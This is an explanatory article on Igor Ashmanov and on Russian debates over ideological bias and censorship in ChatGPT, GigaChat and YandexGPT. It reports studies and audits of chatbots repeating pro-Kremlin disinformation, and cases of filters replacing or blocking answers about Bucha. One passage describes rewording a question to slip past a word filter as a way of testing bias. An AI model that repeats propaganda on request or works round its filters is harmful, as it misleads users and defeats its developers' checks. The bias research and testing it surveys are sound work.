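# Igor Ashmanov on ChatGPT, large language models and ideological bias

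## Who Igor Ashmanov is and how a chatbot comes to have a political slant

Igor Ashmanov (born in Moscow on 9 January 1962) is a Russian software entrepreneur who has worked since the 1980s on programs that process language. He sits on the Council for Civil Society and Human Rights, which advises the Russian president. He often speaks in public about artificial intelligence, especially chatbots such as ChatGPT. These run on large language models, programs that learn to predict the next word from very large amounts of text, which lets them answer questions and write. Ashmanov has argued that Western models carry foreign values into Russia. He also has views on what Russian models ought to say and on what happens to people who rely on chatbots.

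### From a spell checker to social media monitoring

Ashmanov comes from a family of mathematicians and graduated in abstract algebra from Moscow State University in 1983. He joined the artificial intelligence department of the Dorodnitsyn Computing Centre, a Soviet research institute, and worked on a system that could hold a discussion in ordinary language. In 1987 he moved to the team behind ORFO, a spell checker for Russian. Most of the developers, including the team leader, left for the United States around the time of the failed coup of August 1991. Ashmanov stayed and took over the project. In 1994 Microsoft chose ORFO for the Russian edition of Office. His 1995 dissertation, on the architecture of applied language software, drew on ORFO.

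After a few years making electronic dictionaries, he went to Rambler, a Russian web portal with its own search engine, where he ran software development and then, briefly, operations. He left in May 2001 and founded Ashmanov & Partners the same year. The company's main business is search engine optimisation, which means getting clients' pages to appear higher in search results. It also built a spam filter, which the antivirus firm Kaspersky Lab bought in 2005 for an estimated $3 million. He has therefore worked commercially on both ranking pages and automatically blocking text, and both matter for chatbots.

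Ashmanov has also built chatbots. In 2005 he and his wife, Natalya Kasperskaya, founded Nanosemantics, which makes automated assistants for banks, phone companies and shops. On a website it opened in 2009, visitors created more than 2.3 million chatbot characters. Much of the company's work used its own scripting language, in which an author writes the scenarios a bot can follow. A large language model has no such script, and its makers cannot read through its answers in advance. Much of Ashmanov's experience is therefore with chatbots that were easier to control than the ones he now criticises.

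Ashmanov & Partners founded Kribrum in 2010 with InfoWatch, a company that sells protection against data leaks. Kribrum collects and analyses social media posts. Kasperskaya built up InfoWatch, and IntelliNews' *Natalya Kasperskaya* (2026) describes her as a major lobbyist for Russian IT with little influence over the government's plans to control the internet. Kribrum's early customers were brands that wanted to know what people wrote about them. A communications ministry fund invested in the company in 2016. OpenSanctions' *Igor Stanislavovich ASHMANOV* reproduces an entry saying that the digital ministry gave Kribrum a grant in 2022 for a system to detect "destructive" behaviour by social media users. The entry comes from the anti-corruption foundation of the late opposition leader Alexei Navalny, which is not a neutral source. Meduza's *the information nation* (2019) called Ashmanov one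 of the few Russian IT entrepreneurs to defend the "Yarovaya" anti-terrorism laws, which require phone and internet companies to store users' messages, and reported an allegation that he had profited from them.

Ashmanov has first-hand knowledge of language software and a business interest in Russian AI and in monitoring. Nanosemantics counts Sberbank among its clients and Yandex among its partners, and those two companies make the best-known Russian chatbots. In 2019 a state technology programme put 300 million roubles (about $4.6 million at the time) into a voice assistant project that included Nanosemantics. If the Russian state buys more domestic AI, or more surveillance of what people read and write, firms he founded stand to gain. His arguments could still be right, and he doesn't always promote Russian AI. The headline of Nakanune.RU's interview *Ashmanov* quotes him as conceding that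 Russia will not catch up with the United States in AI and needs "asymmetric" measures.

The Council of the European Union's *Proposal of the High Representative of the Union for Foreign Affairs* (2023) listed Ashmanov as chief executive of Ashmanov & Partners, president of Kribrum and a member of the Human Rights Council. It proposed sanctions on the ground that he had justified the invasion of Ukraine, spread disinformation about it and called for stricter war censorship. Lursoft's *Igor Stanislavovitj ASJMANOV*, a Latvian copy of the sanctions record, dates the listing to 25 February 2023 and still showed the same posts in November 2025. This is weak evidence that he still holds them, since such records tend to keep their old wording. Putin's campaign website is better evidence. According to the Navalny foundation's entry in OpenSanctions, the website gave the same three posts in 2024,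 when Ashmanov was one of Putin's authorised representatives in the presidential election, as he had been in 2018. None of these records lists a post for him at Nanosemantics.

### What the Human Rights Council can do

A presidential decree created the Council in 2004 to help the president protect human rights. It is unrelated to the United Nations body of the same name. Members can put a case to the president, who meets them once a year, and Ashmanov spoke to Putin about AI in December 2025. But the Council does not pass laws, and no ministry or company has to follow its advice.

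The president also decides who belongs to it. The Moscow Times (2019) counted 62 members, some with pro-Kremlin views and others with opposition views. That autumn, several liberal members lost their seats and the journalist Valery Fadeyev became chairman. The political scientist Ekaterina Schulmann greeted the news on Facebook with "Everyone is free!" The Moscow Times' *Putin Adds War Supporters to Russia's Human Rights Council* (2025) described a council of around 60 members with increasingly pro-Kremlin stances. Putin had just appointed four new members and dropped several old ones, but not Ashmanov.

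Fadeyev still held the chair in November 2026, when *Fadeyev Speaks on the Risks of Digitalisation and the Spread of AI* (Kondratyeva, 2026) reported his view that AI already brings risks of surveillance and manipulation. He and Ashmanov often talk about the same things, so their statements are easy to confuse. Each man speaks for himself, and his remarks are not Russian policy or binding on anyone at Sber or Yandex.

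### Four places where a slant gets in

An ideological bias is a systematic lean in a model's answers towards one side of a political or moral dispute, so one strange answer doesn't establish it. To see where a lean could come from, suppose a user asks a chatbot whether the Soviet Union invaded Poland in September 1939. Historians know that the Red Army crossed the Polish border on 17 September, sixteen days after Germany attacked, and that the two powers divided the country along lines close to those they had agreed in secret. The dispute is over what to call this. Polish and most Western historians call it an "invasion", while Soviet textbooks described it as a "liberation campaign" on behalf of Ukrainians and Belarusians. Russian officials still defend versions of the Soviet account.

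In **pretraining**, the first stage, the model predicts each next word in a huge collection of texts and is adjusted to give more probability to the word that actually came next. For any given opening, its average error is smallest when its probabilities match the proportions in the texts. Suppose that after the words "On 17 September 1939 the Soviet Union", 80 texts in 100 continue with "invaded" and 20 with "entered". The model will end up giving the two words probabilities near 0.8 and 0.2. Real models generalise across thousands of phrasings, so the match is less exact, but training still moves them towards the proportions in the texts. The imbalance can grow when the chatbot writes an answer. If it always picks the most likely word, it will write "invaded" every time, although 20 texts in 100 say "entered".

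Asking in Russian makes the model rely more on what it learned from Russian texts, where the proportions are probably different, although much carries over from English. Even a developer who has never thought about Poland can shift the proportions by removing Soviet textbooks from the collection as low-quality material or adding a state-approved archive.

A model fresh from pretraining only continues text, and might respond to the question about Poland with five more exam questions about Poland. So developers fine-tune it, starting with example answers that people have written. They also have raters compare pairs of answers, train a second program to predict which answer the raters will prefer, and adjust the chatbot until it scores well with that program. One draft answer to the Poland question might say flatly that the USSR invaded as Hitler's partner, while another might give the facts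 and then report both names for the events. If the company tells raters to favour balance on disputed history, they will prefer the second draft. If it tells them to follow the national school curriculum, they may prefer neither. If it gives them no guidance on this, they fall back on what they learned at school, so raters in Warsaw and raters in Moscow could turn the same pretrained model into two quite different chatbots.

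A filter is a separate program or rule that blocks certain questions or answers. It can be as simple as a list of words. If "Poland" and "1939" together trigger it, the user gets a refusal, perhaps phrased as a polite suggestion to talk about something else, even though the model could have given a decent answer. A pattern of refusals can create a political slant even when no single refusal takes a side. A chatbot might discuss at length the deal Britain and France struck with Hitler at Munich in 1938, but change the subject when the user brings up the Soviet deal with him in 1939. A critic could read every answer that chatbot gives without finding a biased sentence. Adding a word to a filter's list takes minutes, while retraining a model can take weeks.

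**Web search.** Many chatbots send the user's question to a search engine, then give the model the text of the top results to write an answer from. Those few pages then affect the answer more than what the model learned in pretraining. If a foreign ministry's essay ranks first, or if a regulator has blocked the website of a Polish archive, the answer about 1939 changes even though the model is the same, and it can change again next week. Ashmanov & Partners has sold search engine optimization since 2001, and people who know that trade can also write pages for chatbots to find.

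### A slant nobody chose and a slant somebody imposed

A chatbot may use the word "invaded" because the web text it learned from was lopsided or because of an instruction to raters, so an outsider can learn very little about intent from the answer alone. Other evidence can reveal intent, such as a law, a leaked list of blocked words, the guidelines a company gives its raters, or an admission by one of its engineers.

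Experiments can also help. A tester can put the same question in several languages, switch off web search or, if the developer has published the model, run it without the company's filters. The simplest test is to reword the question. If the refusal disappears when the user writes "the autumn after Munich" instead of "1939", a word filter very likely caused it. A filter is always a choice because somebody has to write it, though the motive may be fear of a lawsuit or a fine more than any conviction about Poland. A slant that comes from pretraining is much harder to attribute to anyone.

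Some political slants fall between accidental and deliberate. If a developer measures a slant it didn't design and releases the model anyway, it has arguably chosen that slant.

A well-designed set of questions is enough to show that Western models lean towards Western views. Showing that the West made them lean that way requires evidence about people and their decisions, though someone in Ashmanov's position may be tempted to infer it from the lean alone. Accusing a Russian company of building propaganda into its chatbot requires the same kind of evidence.

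### The setting: November 2022 to November 2023

The American company OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. It did not offer the service in Russia, but many Russians found ways to use it. Two Russian companies responded within six months. Sber, the country's largest bank and majority state-owned, opened its chatbot GigaChat to testers in April 2023. In May, Yandex, which runs Russia's leading search engine, added its language model YandexGPT to its voice assistant Alisa.

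Putin discussed the subject on 24 November 2023, in a speech at AI Journey, a conference in Moscow. According to Meduza's *‘Cancellation in the digital space’* (2023), he called the dominance of Western systems in Russia dangerous and unacceptable. He argued that some Western search engines work selectively. A machine that has only English-language data, he said, may treat Russian science, music and literature as if they did not exist, and this amounts to cancelling Russian culture. He wanted Russian models that rest on traditional values and the languages of Russia's peoples, while also drawing on world culture. He opposed banning the technology because he said it would then develop elsewhere.

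Putin described a slant that can arise from the training data without anyone intending it. But he called it cancellation and xenophobia, which suggest hostility, and he offered no evidence of that beyond a reference to "certain Western standards" (in Meduza's paraphrase). He also overstated the effect, since a great deal has been written in English about Tolstoy and Dostoevsky. A model trained only on English text would learn a lot about Russian culture, but mostly as foreigners have described it.

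## The claim that Western models carry foreign values and censorship

In his 2023 speech, Putin made most of an argument that Russian officials and executives have repeated since. Its first premise is that Western models absorb the outlook of the texts they learn from and of the people who train them. The second is that this outlook shows in their answers about Russia. The third is that the result is censorship, with somebody keeping Russian views out, rather than just bias. A person could accept the first two premises and reject the third.

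### Who makes the argument

No dated quotation from 2023 to 2026 has been found in which Ashmanov makes this argument about ChatGPT or any other Western model. He may well have made it, and the Kremlin's transcripts of the Council's meetings with Putin would be a sensible place to look. But his colleagues' statements don't establish his own views, so there are no grounds yet for attributing any of the three premises to him. The headline of his Nakanune.RU interview is about who is ahead in AI rather than whose values it carries.

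His best-documented remark on chatbots concerns Russian ones. At a forum in May 2024 he objected to telling a child that one source blames Russians for the killings in Bucha, a town near Kyiv, while another calls them an American and Ukrainian fake. "The child should have one answer," he said, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia's Human Rights Chief Slams Chatbots for Dodging Ukraine War Questions* (2024). This is hard to reconcile with a complaint about Western bias, because by that standard even a perfectly balanced foreign chatbot would be unsuitable for children.

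Others have stated the first premise outright. The Moscow Times' *Embarrassingly for the Kremlin, Russian AI Isn't Good Enough* (2024) reports that Putin said in 2023 that Western models reflect a part of Western ethics that Russia objects to. On 26 November 2026 the newspaper Argumenty i Fakty reported his stronger claim that a model trained on foreign values suggests them to people without their noticing. Whether chatbots change people's opinions is a separate question. TASS's *Country cannot achieve sovereignty without its own AI model* reports that Alexander Vedyakhin, a senior executive at Sber, a bank that makes a competing model, called ChatGPT a good model with values "different from traditional ones". He added that no global model meets a country's need for one that understands its language, dialects and culture.

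### Fadeyev's two verdicts on ChatGPT

Fadeyev, the Council's chairman, has judged ChatGPT twice, ten months apart, and reached different conclusions. At the May 2024 forum, he said two Russian assistants had refused to answer questions about Bucha and the legal status of the Donetsk and Luhansk regions. He said ChatGPT gave one side's opinion and then the other's, though he had expected harsh Western propaganda. He found this vague but still considered it an answer.

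On 27 March 2025, at an education forum in St Petersburg, Ashmanov complained of "harsh, ideological answers". The state broadcaster RT reported the speech in *ChatGPT is Russophobic* (2025), which gives two of the questions: who won the Second World War, and why Russia's liberal community hates its country. No account of the speech from an independent outlet has surfaced.

OpenAI updated ChatGPT several times between the two dates, so the model may have changed, but Fadeyev also asked different questions, and two anecdotes can't show which change explains the different answers. The question about liberals assumes that they hate Russia. An answer that accepts this will denounce them, and one that disputes it will sound like an opponent's. Even the question about the war has a correct answer, "the Allies", that could annoy a listener who expected the Soviet Union to come first.

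I'd be inclined to trust the first verdict more, if only because Fadeyev expected to find the opposite.

The questions were also about the war, where a slant against Moscow should be easiest to find. His praise is open to question, though, because a chatbot that presents the Bucha massacre as one opinion against another is arguably biased towards Moscow. The UN human rights office has documented dozens of unlawful killings committed there while Russian troops held the town.

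### Whether models take after their makers

The first premise has decent support. *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (Buyl, Rogiers et al., 2024) asked a range of popular models to describe prominent and controversial figures from recent history, in English and in Chinese, and scored how favourable each description was. Because the models never had to state an opinion, they were less likely to give polite, evasive answers. The same model's descriptions differed in favourability between the two languages, and Western and non-Western models differed on figures involved in geopolitical conflicts. Western models also differed among themselves, for instance over social inequality, so "Western values" is a less precise label than the argument needs.

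Comparing finished models can't reveal a developer's intent, though. A Russian study, which the magazine Profile summarised in August 2026, goes a little further, finding that models pick up the values of the people who train them, especially during fine-tuning. GigaChat and YandexGPT are fine-tuned in Russia and reproduce Russian context more accurately.

The same researchers found that the language of a question affects the answer more than the choice of model does. If the finding holds, a Russian user's answers would change less after switching from ChatGPT to GigaChat than after switching from Russian to English. This would weaken the argument that Russians should give up ChatGPT because of its values.

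Journalists at Holod, an independent Russian outlet, tested the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025. Meduza's *Certain topics are temporarily restricted* (2025) described its answers about the war in Ukraine as "fairly straightforward", although users had found that it avoided discussing the Tiananmen Square protests of 1989. So a model doesn't have to be American to discuss the war plainly. However, DeepSeek probably learned from much of the same English-language web as American models, so it is a less independent check than it seems.

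### ChatGPT's account of the conflict in Ukraine

*On the Ideological Biases of Generative AI* (Baysha and Trofimov, 2026) makes the most detailed case for the second premise. Baysha and Trofimov, who both work at the Higher School of Economics in Moscow, asked the free version of GPT-5, in English, to act as a political consultant and explain the origins of the conflict between Russia and Ukraine. Their prompt asked about the roles of Russia and the West in the Maidan protests of 2013–14, which led to the fall of President Viktor Yanukovych, and in the war in Donbas that followed. ChatGPT's answer was 958 words long.

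They read this text with two methods from discourse analysis. One looks at which ideas a text links together and which it leaves out. The other looks at grammar, especially sentences that hide who did something. For example, ChatGPT wrote that Yanukovych's decision to suspend an agreement with the EU triggered the protests, which made the protests appear to have no organisers.

Some of their findings are hard to dismiss. In ChatGPT's account, Russia wants to keep Ukraine in its orbit and use it as a buffer, while the West supports the protesters politically and talks to the opposition. The account presents Russia as pursuing its interests and the West as mostly well-intentioned, although the EU also had interests in the agreement. ChatGPT listed what the agreement meant to many protesters, such as the rule of law and less corruption, but left out the Ukrainians who associated the protests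 with extremism and dependence on the West.

But the same 958 words also include several points in Russia's favour. ChatGPT wrote that Yanukovych's removal had not followed every constitutional procedure and that people in Donbas feared nationalist policies. It mentioned Ukraine's reluctance to give Donbas the special status set out in the Minsk peace agreements. It also wrote that Russia saw Ukraine's growing cooperation with NATO as an existential threat. Baysha and Trofimov discuss these passages but find them too weak. They consider the phrase about constitutional procedures, for instance, a euphemism for a coup. Their conclusion that ChatGPT told a black-and-white story without any of the important nuances seems too strong for the text they quote.

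The bigger problem is that they compare the answer with their own account, which gives one side of the dispute. In that account, radical nationalists played the decisive part in an entirely unconstitutional coup, and Germany and France never wanted the Minsk agreements to work. Someone who started from the Ukrainian government's account could apply the same methods to the same text and find a bias towards Moscow. At least one of their citations is also weak. To show that half of Ukraine's population did not support the Maidan, they cite a 2014 poll that, according to its title, covered the south-east.

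Baysha and Trofimov also analysed only one answer. Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a different memo the next time. If the researchers had asked 20 times and judged 18 answers slanted, the true rate of slanted answers would lie between about 68% and 99%, at the usual 95% confidence level. With one slanted answer out of one, the rate could be anywhere from 2.5% to 100%. They did not ask in Russian or put the question to a second model either, so we can't tell how much of the slant is specific to ChatGPT.

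### The opposite complaint

Soon after ChatGPT became available in Ukraine without a VPN, the Ukrainian Centre for Democracy and Rule of Law made the opposite accusation, complaining in *ChatGPT is a Russian propaganda “consumer”* that ChatGPT used Russian propaganda narratives about the war.

The psychologists Robert Vallone, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper documented this pattern in 1985. They showed the same television news reports about a massacre in Beirut to pro-Israeli and pro-Arab students, and each group thought the reports were biased against its own side. Complaints from both directions make any single complaint poor evidence of bias in ChatGPT, though they don't prove that it is neutral.

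NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, has collected data on the Ukrainian worry. *Don't ask ChatGPT* (Danshyna, 2025) reports that the company tested ten leading chatbots on claims from "Pravda", a pro-Kremlin network that published 3.6 million articles in a year, partly to influence chatbots. The chatbots repeated the claims in 33% of cases. NewsGuard presented each claim in three ways: as a neutral question, as a question that assumed the claim was true, and as a request from someone who wanted to spread it. The 33% therefore partly reflects how readily chatbots do what a propagandist asks. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that Western models exclude Russian messages.

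Maxim Alyukov, Mykola Makhortykh and colleagues replied in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review* in August 2025. In their own test of ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Grok, only 5% of answers repeated disinformation, and 8% referred to Kremlin-linked disinformation sites, mostly with a warning that the source was unverified or disputed. They attribute these references to questions so narrow that reliable outlets have written little about them, which leaves a chatbot with web search few other pages to use.

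That explanation also applies to a Western lean. If few Russian accounts of an event exist in English, an answer in English will rest on Western ones even if nobody has removed anything. NewsGuard's audit can't measure a lean because it used only false claims that suit the Kremlin. A chatbot that repeated those claims might repeat false Ukrainian ones just as often.

### From a lean to censorship

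Censorship requires someone to withhold something, and Chinese chatbots are a clear example. *Controlling information in the age of AI* describes a test of three of them, including Baidu's and Alibaba's, using questions in simplified Chinese from accounts set to New York. All three kept strictly to Beijing's official narratives, and the testers found censorship in real time. Chinese regulations require such services to uphold "core socialist values", so the censorship is clearly intentional, whereas no American law prescribes what a chatbot must say about Russia.

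The nearest Western parallel comes from a study published in 2025, in which Aleksandra Urman and Mykola Makhortykh put political questions to ChatGPT, Bing Chat and Google's Bard in English, Russian and Ukrainian. Bard often refused to answer questions about Putin in Russian, even when Google's own search engine could find the information. Russian speakers have a real grievance, because they got less information than English speakers did. But the refusals would have withheld criticism of Putin as well as praise, so caution about Russia would explain them at least as well as hostility towards it.

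Baysha and Trofimov point to a different case, in which Motoki and colleagues found that ChatGPT declined to generate images of right-wing American views on racial inequality and transgender people, citing the danger of stereotypes and disinformation. The researchers suspected that OpenAI was blocking right-wing content. Baysha and Trofimov object that private companies decide what is harmful to society without a mandate from it. This is probably the best argument for the third premise, since it concerns decisions that people at these companies make. But the example is about American politics, and Baysha and Trofimov offer no comparable one about Russia.

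They could have cited the European Union's ban on the Russian state broadcasters RT and Sputnik in March 2022. A chatbot that searches the web from inside the EU may find fewer Russian state sources because of this deliberate exclusion. But governments imposed the ban openly, and it covers particular outlets in one region. It is not evidence that OpenAI or Google told its raters to mark down Russian views.

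### What a fair test would need

An answer from ChatGPT that contradicts the Russian government does not by itself show bias. Russia has claimed Donetsk since the autumn of 2022. That October, the UN General Assembly voted 143 to 5, with 35 abstentions, to condemn the annexation of Donetsk and three other Ukrainian regions. A chatbot that calls Donetsk Ukrainian therefore agrees with most of the world, including many non-Western countries. To count that answer as biased, a tester would have to treat Moscow's position as neutral, and would then have to count every correct answer as biased wherever Moscow was wrong.

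Some questions have no such settled answer, for example how far NATO's expansion contributed to the war. Paired questions are a good way to look for a consistent lean on these. A tester could ask whether NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia, which the Security Council had not authorised, was legal, and then ask the same about Russia's invasion of Ukraine. The two cases differ, so the answers needn't match. But if a model kept explaining Western actions by principles and Russian ones by ambition over hundreds of such pairs, it would show the asymmetry Baysha and Trofimov think they saw.

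Besides varying the language and the web search, the tester would have to repeat each question many times. Raters from several countries, including Russia and Ukraine, should score the answers without knowing which model wrote them. Researchers have tried parts of this. In *Comparing Chatbots Trained In Different Languages*, Chayka and Sukhov (2023) put ten political questions to an American and a Russian model in both languages, which helps separate the effect of the language from the maker's. Olga Yamanova (2026), of the Financial University in Moscow, put 43 questions to ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek, YandexGPT, GigaChat and Mistral.

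Most of the results are also old for this field. Google has since renamed Bard, Buyl and colleagues tested models from 2024 or earlier, and the NewsGuard audit and the reply to it both date from 2025. The newest version these studies are known to have tested is GPT-5, which OpenAI has since replaced. A Russian who opens ChatGPT today may therefore get quite different answers.

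## What Ashmanov wants from Russian models such as GigaChat and YandexGPT

Ashmanov made his most explicit demand on Russian chatbots in three sentences at a round table in St Petersburg on 27 May 2024. He didn't mention GigaChat or YandexGPT, and no other statement of his that names either model has come to light. He was talking about two competing voice assistants, Yandex's Alisa and Marusya, from the social media company VK. Alisa had used YandexGPT for a year by then, so his words cover that model at least indirectly. It is a small inference that they also apply to GigaChat, because he stated his point as a general rule.

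### The exchange of May 2024

It began when Fadeyev complained that both assistants dodged questions about Donbas and Bucha, which ChatGPT had at least answered. According to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Head of Russia’s Human Rights Council condemns Yandex voice assistants*, he said the issue was "the nation's attitude to its history", not censorship.

Alexander Kraynov, who directs AI development at Yandex, gave two explanations. The first, a technical one, appears in *The head of the Human Rights Council criticized "Alice" and "Marusya"* (2024), a blog's copy of a Russian news report. Kraynov denied any ideological motive. He said the model imitates the texts it has seen and chooses words partly by chance, so two answers to the same question can have radically different meanings. He added that Yandex does not edit the answers. His second explanation was that mistakes, though harmless on some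 topics, could bring criminal charges on others. He called avoiding the answer "the best thing we can do", since a bad one would most likely get Yandex banned altogether.

The two explanations fit together, because a company that can't predict what its model will write about Bucha can't promise a prosecutor that the answer will be legal. It can only guarantee that the model won't answer. Fear of prosecution was reasonable. Since March 2022 Russian law has punished "false information" about the army with up to 15 years in prison. That December a Moscow court sentenced the opposition politician Ilya Yashin to eight and a half years for a YouTube broadcast about the killings in Bucha, and he was still in prison when Kraynov spoke.

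Refusing to answer was also risky. Earlier that month Dmitry Medvedev, the former president, had called Alisa a "terrible coward" for dodging questions about monuments to the Ukrainian nationalist Stepan Bandera and about an American law on seizing Russian assets. He suggested this was grounds for declaring Yandex's managers foreign agents, a label that brings heavy legal restrictions.

Kraynov's reply did not satisfy Ashmanov, who pointed out that both companies market their assistants as companions for children. He argued that a child should therefore hear one answer about Bucha. The Moscow Times quotes him as saying that even a teenager shouldn't get many points of view on history.

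But Alisa had refused to answer rather than offer many points of view. ChatGPT was the chatbot that had presented two opinions, and Fadeyev had just given it grudging credit for doing so. Fadeyev was therefore asking Yandex for an assistant that would answer, while Ashmanov wanted one that would give a single point of view. Ashmanov may also have been reacting to Kraynov's remark about chance. An assistant whose answers can reverse their meaning from one day to the next is a poor companion for a six-year-old on any topic.

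### Four ways to answer a question about Bucha

Russian troops held Bucha for most of March 2022. In a report that December, the UN human rights office documented the killing of 73 civilians there and said it was still checking 105 more alleged cases. It also examined 100 killings across the Kyiv, Chernihiv and Sumy regions in detail and classed 57 of them as summary executions. Russia denies responsibility. Its defence ministry said no resident had suffered violence while its troops held the town, and it called the footage of bodies a provocation. But satellite images from mid-March show bodies on Yablunska Street, where people found them after the Russians had left.

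A chatbot can refuse the question. It then tells no lie, but the child learns only that the subject is off limits.

It can report both that Ukraine and the UN blame Russian troops and that Russia says the scene was staged. Each is an accurate report of what that side says, but the child doesn't learn that the first account rests on bodies, witnesses and satellite images and the second mainly on a ministry's statements.

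The model can give a single answer that someone in authority has chosen beforehand. That answer would be "a provocation" in Moscow and "a Russian war crime" in Kyiv.

Or it can give a judgement that follows the evidence. It would state that Russian forces killed civilians in Bucha, explain how investigators know this, note Russia's denial, and identify what is less certain, such as the full death toll and who gave which orders.

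The last two can look the same, since Kyiv's prescribed answer might match a judgement from the evidence word for word. But new forensic findings should change the judgement, while the prescribed answer stays the same until the authority changes it.

Ashmanov's complaint about two-sided answers is sound in the case of Bucha. Few people would want a chatbot to tell a child that some sources accept the Holocaust and others dispute it. But a chatbot can give a single answer in two ways, and in his reported remarks Ashmanov didn't say which he meant.

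Making a language model give a prescribed answer is also harder than it sounds. Sber's image generator, Kandinsky 2.1, illustrates the difficulty. In spring 2023 Sergei Mironov, the leader of a party in parliament, complained to the prosecutor general that the program would not draw the Russian flag, though it drew the American and Ukrainian ones correctly. Prosecutors summoned people from Sber and Yandex and advised them to be more careful. German Gref, the head of Sber, later said that the program no longer generates state symbols. It shows a ready-made picture instead, which Gref conceded makes it somewhat less creative.

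A ready-made picture works for a flag because a flag has one correct appearance. But a child who hears the prescribed answer about Bucha can ask who the dead people were, and then why they were lying in the road. Each follow-up needs its own script, and outside the script the model's answer is again a guess. Ashmanov's company spent years writing such scripts for banks and phone companies, whose customers ask a much narrower range of questions.

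### Companions, certainty and the state's account

His argument needs three premises. He stated two of them, that companies sell these assistants as companions for children and that children need certainty. No report of his remarks includes the third, that the state's account is the right one to give. In practice, his demand comes close to requiring that account, because a Russian company that chose the other answer would risk prosecution.

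The first premise has some merit. A child talks to a smart speaker much as it would talk to an adult in the room, and doesn't compare sources. A company that profits from this trust takes on duties that a search engine may not have. But everyone else uses the same assistant. Straight Arrow News' *‘Alice,’ Russia’s AI, says ‘better keep quiet’ on Putin, political questions* puts Alisa's audience at an estimated 66 million people a month, and a rule written for six-year-olds would determine the answers all of them get. A separate children's mode would meet Ashmanov's concern with much less effect on other users. He has not been quoted on that option.

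As for certainty, the psychologist Deanna Kuhn has described how ideas about knowledge develop. Young children treat a claim as simply true or false. Many adolescents notice that experts disagree and decide that everything is a matter of opinion. Only some people go on to learn that evidence can make one opinion better than another. A chatbot that only lists two views of Bucha could well push a teenager towards "it's all opinion", and this is the best argument for Ashmanov's premise. But his remedy would keep the teenager at the earlier stage of treating claims as simply true or false. Avishag Reisman published a trial in 2012 in which 16- and 17-year-olds in five San Francisco high schools spent six months working through conflicting historical documents. They did better than students in ordinary lessons at both historical reasoning and remembering facts. Their teachers helped them weigh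 the documents, which a bare list of opinions doesn't do. So Ashmanov's rule is defensible for small children but much harder to defend for the teenagers he explicitly included.

The third premise has some basis in normal practice, since every state has a curriculum and German law even punishes Holocaust denial. But Germany's answer is acceptable because the evidence supports it, and the evidence on Bucha goes against Moscow's account. Prescribed answers have also failed in Russia before. In 1940 the Soviet secret police shot about 22,000 Polish officers and other prisoners, many of them in the Katyn forest. From 1943 until 1990, the Soviet Union's official answer was that the Germans had done it.

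Ashmanov wants Russian children to get one answer, but he is not on record complaining that Western chatbots censor Russian views. Fadeyev objected in March 2025 to ChatGPT's "harsh, ideological answers"; this report earlier attributed that objection to Ashmanov by mistake. A person could consistently hold both views by arguing that each country should decide what its own children hear. That argument gives up the objection to censorship as such, and it gives Ukraine and Poland the same right. It is harder to reconcile Ashmanov's rule with the objection that ChatGPT withholds one side of a dispute, because his rule deliberately does the same.

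### How often Russian models refuse

*What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025), by Noels and colleagues at Ghent University, is the most careful measurement of this censorship. They asked 14 models from Western countries, China and Russia about a wide range of political figures, in all six official languages of the United Nations. They counted refusals, error messages and canned denials as hard censorship, and the omission or playing down of key facts as soft censorship. They found censorship in models from all three places, mostly aimed at each developer's home audience.

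*Censored AI*, by the Lithuanian civil resistance group Respublica, adds figures from a Ghent audit of the same design. YandexGPT refused 27% of the questions when asked in Russian and far fewer in other languages, and the two Russian models censored more than the Chinese ones. Respublica takes the gap between languages as proof that the aim is to isolate Russians from information. Kraynov's explanation would also account for the gap, because Russian prosecutors are much more likely to care about what Alisa tells Russians than about what it tells foreigners.

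A second test in the same article had the opposite result. The testers, whom Respublica doesn't name, put seven Kremlin narratives to Alisa. It refused 86% of the time in English but never in Russian, where it reproduced the Kremlin's version in 86% of cases. That is six out of seven, so one different answer would have changed either figure by about 14 percentage points. Respublica presents both tests without mentioning that they disagree about the language in which Yandex's system refuses more often. Both results could be right, because the topics differed and the bare model may behave differently from the assistant built on it.

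If the second result holds up, Alisa already does something like what Ashmanov asked for, at least on some questions in Russian. Respublica also mentions a later ranking by a Russian state academy that put Alisa first for agreement with national values. No evidence connects either result to his remarks.

Alisa has given two of the four kinds of answer about Bucha within seconds of each other. When asked whether Ukraine staged the massacre, it wrote that there was no evidence of this and that testimony and investigations pointed to the Russian military. That text then disappeared, and a line about topics on which it is better to stay silent replaced it. A filter that runs after the model writes its answer would explain this. The model had learned what the evidence shows, but the company or its lawyers preferred a refusal.

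Sber similarly runs a separate censorship model on top of GigaChat, according to Mironenko in *How Russia is losing the AI race*. He says the filtering is so strict that the chatbot is "simply unusable", but he gives no refusal rate. As a bank that wants customers, Sber has a strong incentive to loosen such a filter.

### "We will not catch up"

Ashmanov's other documented view is that Russia won't catch up with the United States in AI and needs asymmetric action. It comes from the headline of his July 2026 interview with Nakanune.RU. The site's summary lists blocked websites, VPNs, deepfakes and digitalisation among the topics. Neither the headline, the summary, nor any other account of the interview explains what the asymmetric action would be.

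In the 1980s Soviet scientists recommended an "asymmetric response" to Ronald Reagan's planned missile shield, meaning cheap ways to defeat it instead of an expensive Soviet copy. Applied to AI, the phrase could mean building on other countries' free models, specialising in a few industries or restricting foreign chatbots inside Russia. These are very different policies, and nothing in the headline points to one over the others.

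The first half of the headline is easier to check, and most of the evidence supports it. Business FM reported that at a security conference in September 2026, Yandex's director of AI development said unequal access to computing power would make Russia fall behind. Other participants agreed that Russia already trailed the United States and China and that the gap would grow. Mironenko quotes the machine learning specialist Valery Babushkin as saying Russia is "about a generation and a half" behind. He blames a shortage of chips, high interest rates and the departure of engineers, some of them from Yandex to OpenAI.

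Older test scores also show GigaChat behind American models. GigaChat MAX reached 80% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in dozens of subjects, in late 2024. Dubow (2025), in *Russian AI Struggles in Its Own Language*, notes that American models had done so more than a year earlier.

Kiselev (2026), in *Russia Is Not Even a Contender in the Global AI Race*, is gloomier than Ashmanov. He describes GigaChat as a niche product for the domestic market, especially the state sector, and blames weak property rights and courts that don't protect entrepreneurs. If he is right, even well-chosen technical measures won't help much. Kirill Chernovol is less pessimistic. In the Gaidar Institute's *Kirill Chernovol*, he says that the United States and China share the market, but Russia could still find a place among the secondary AI powers.

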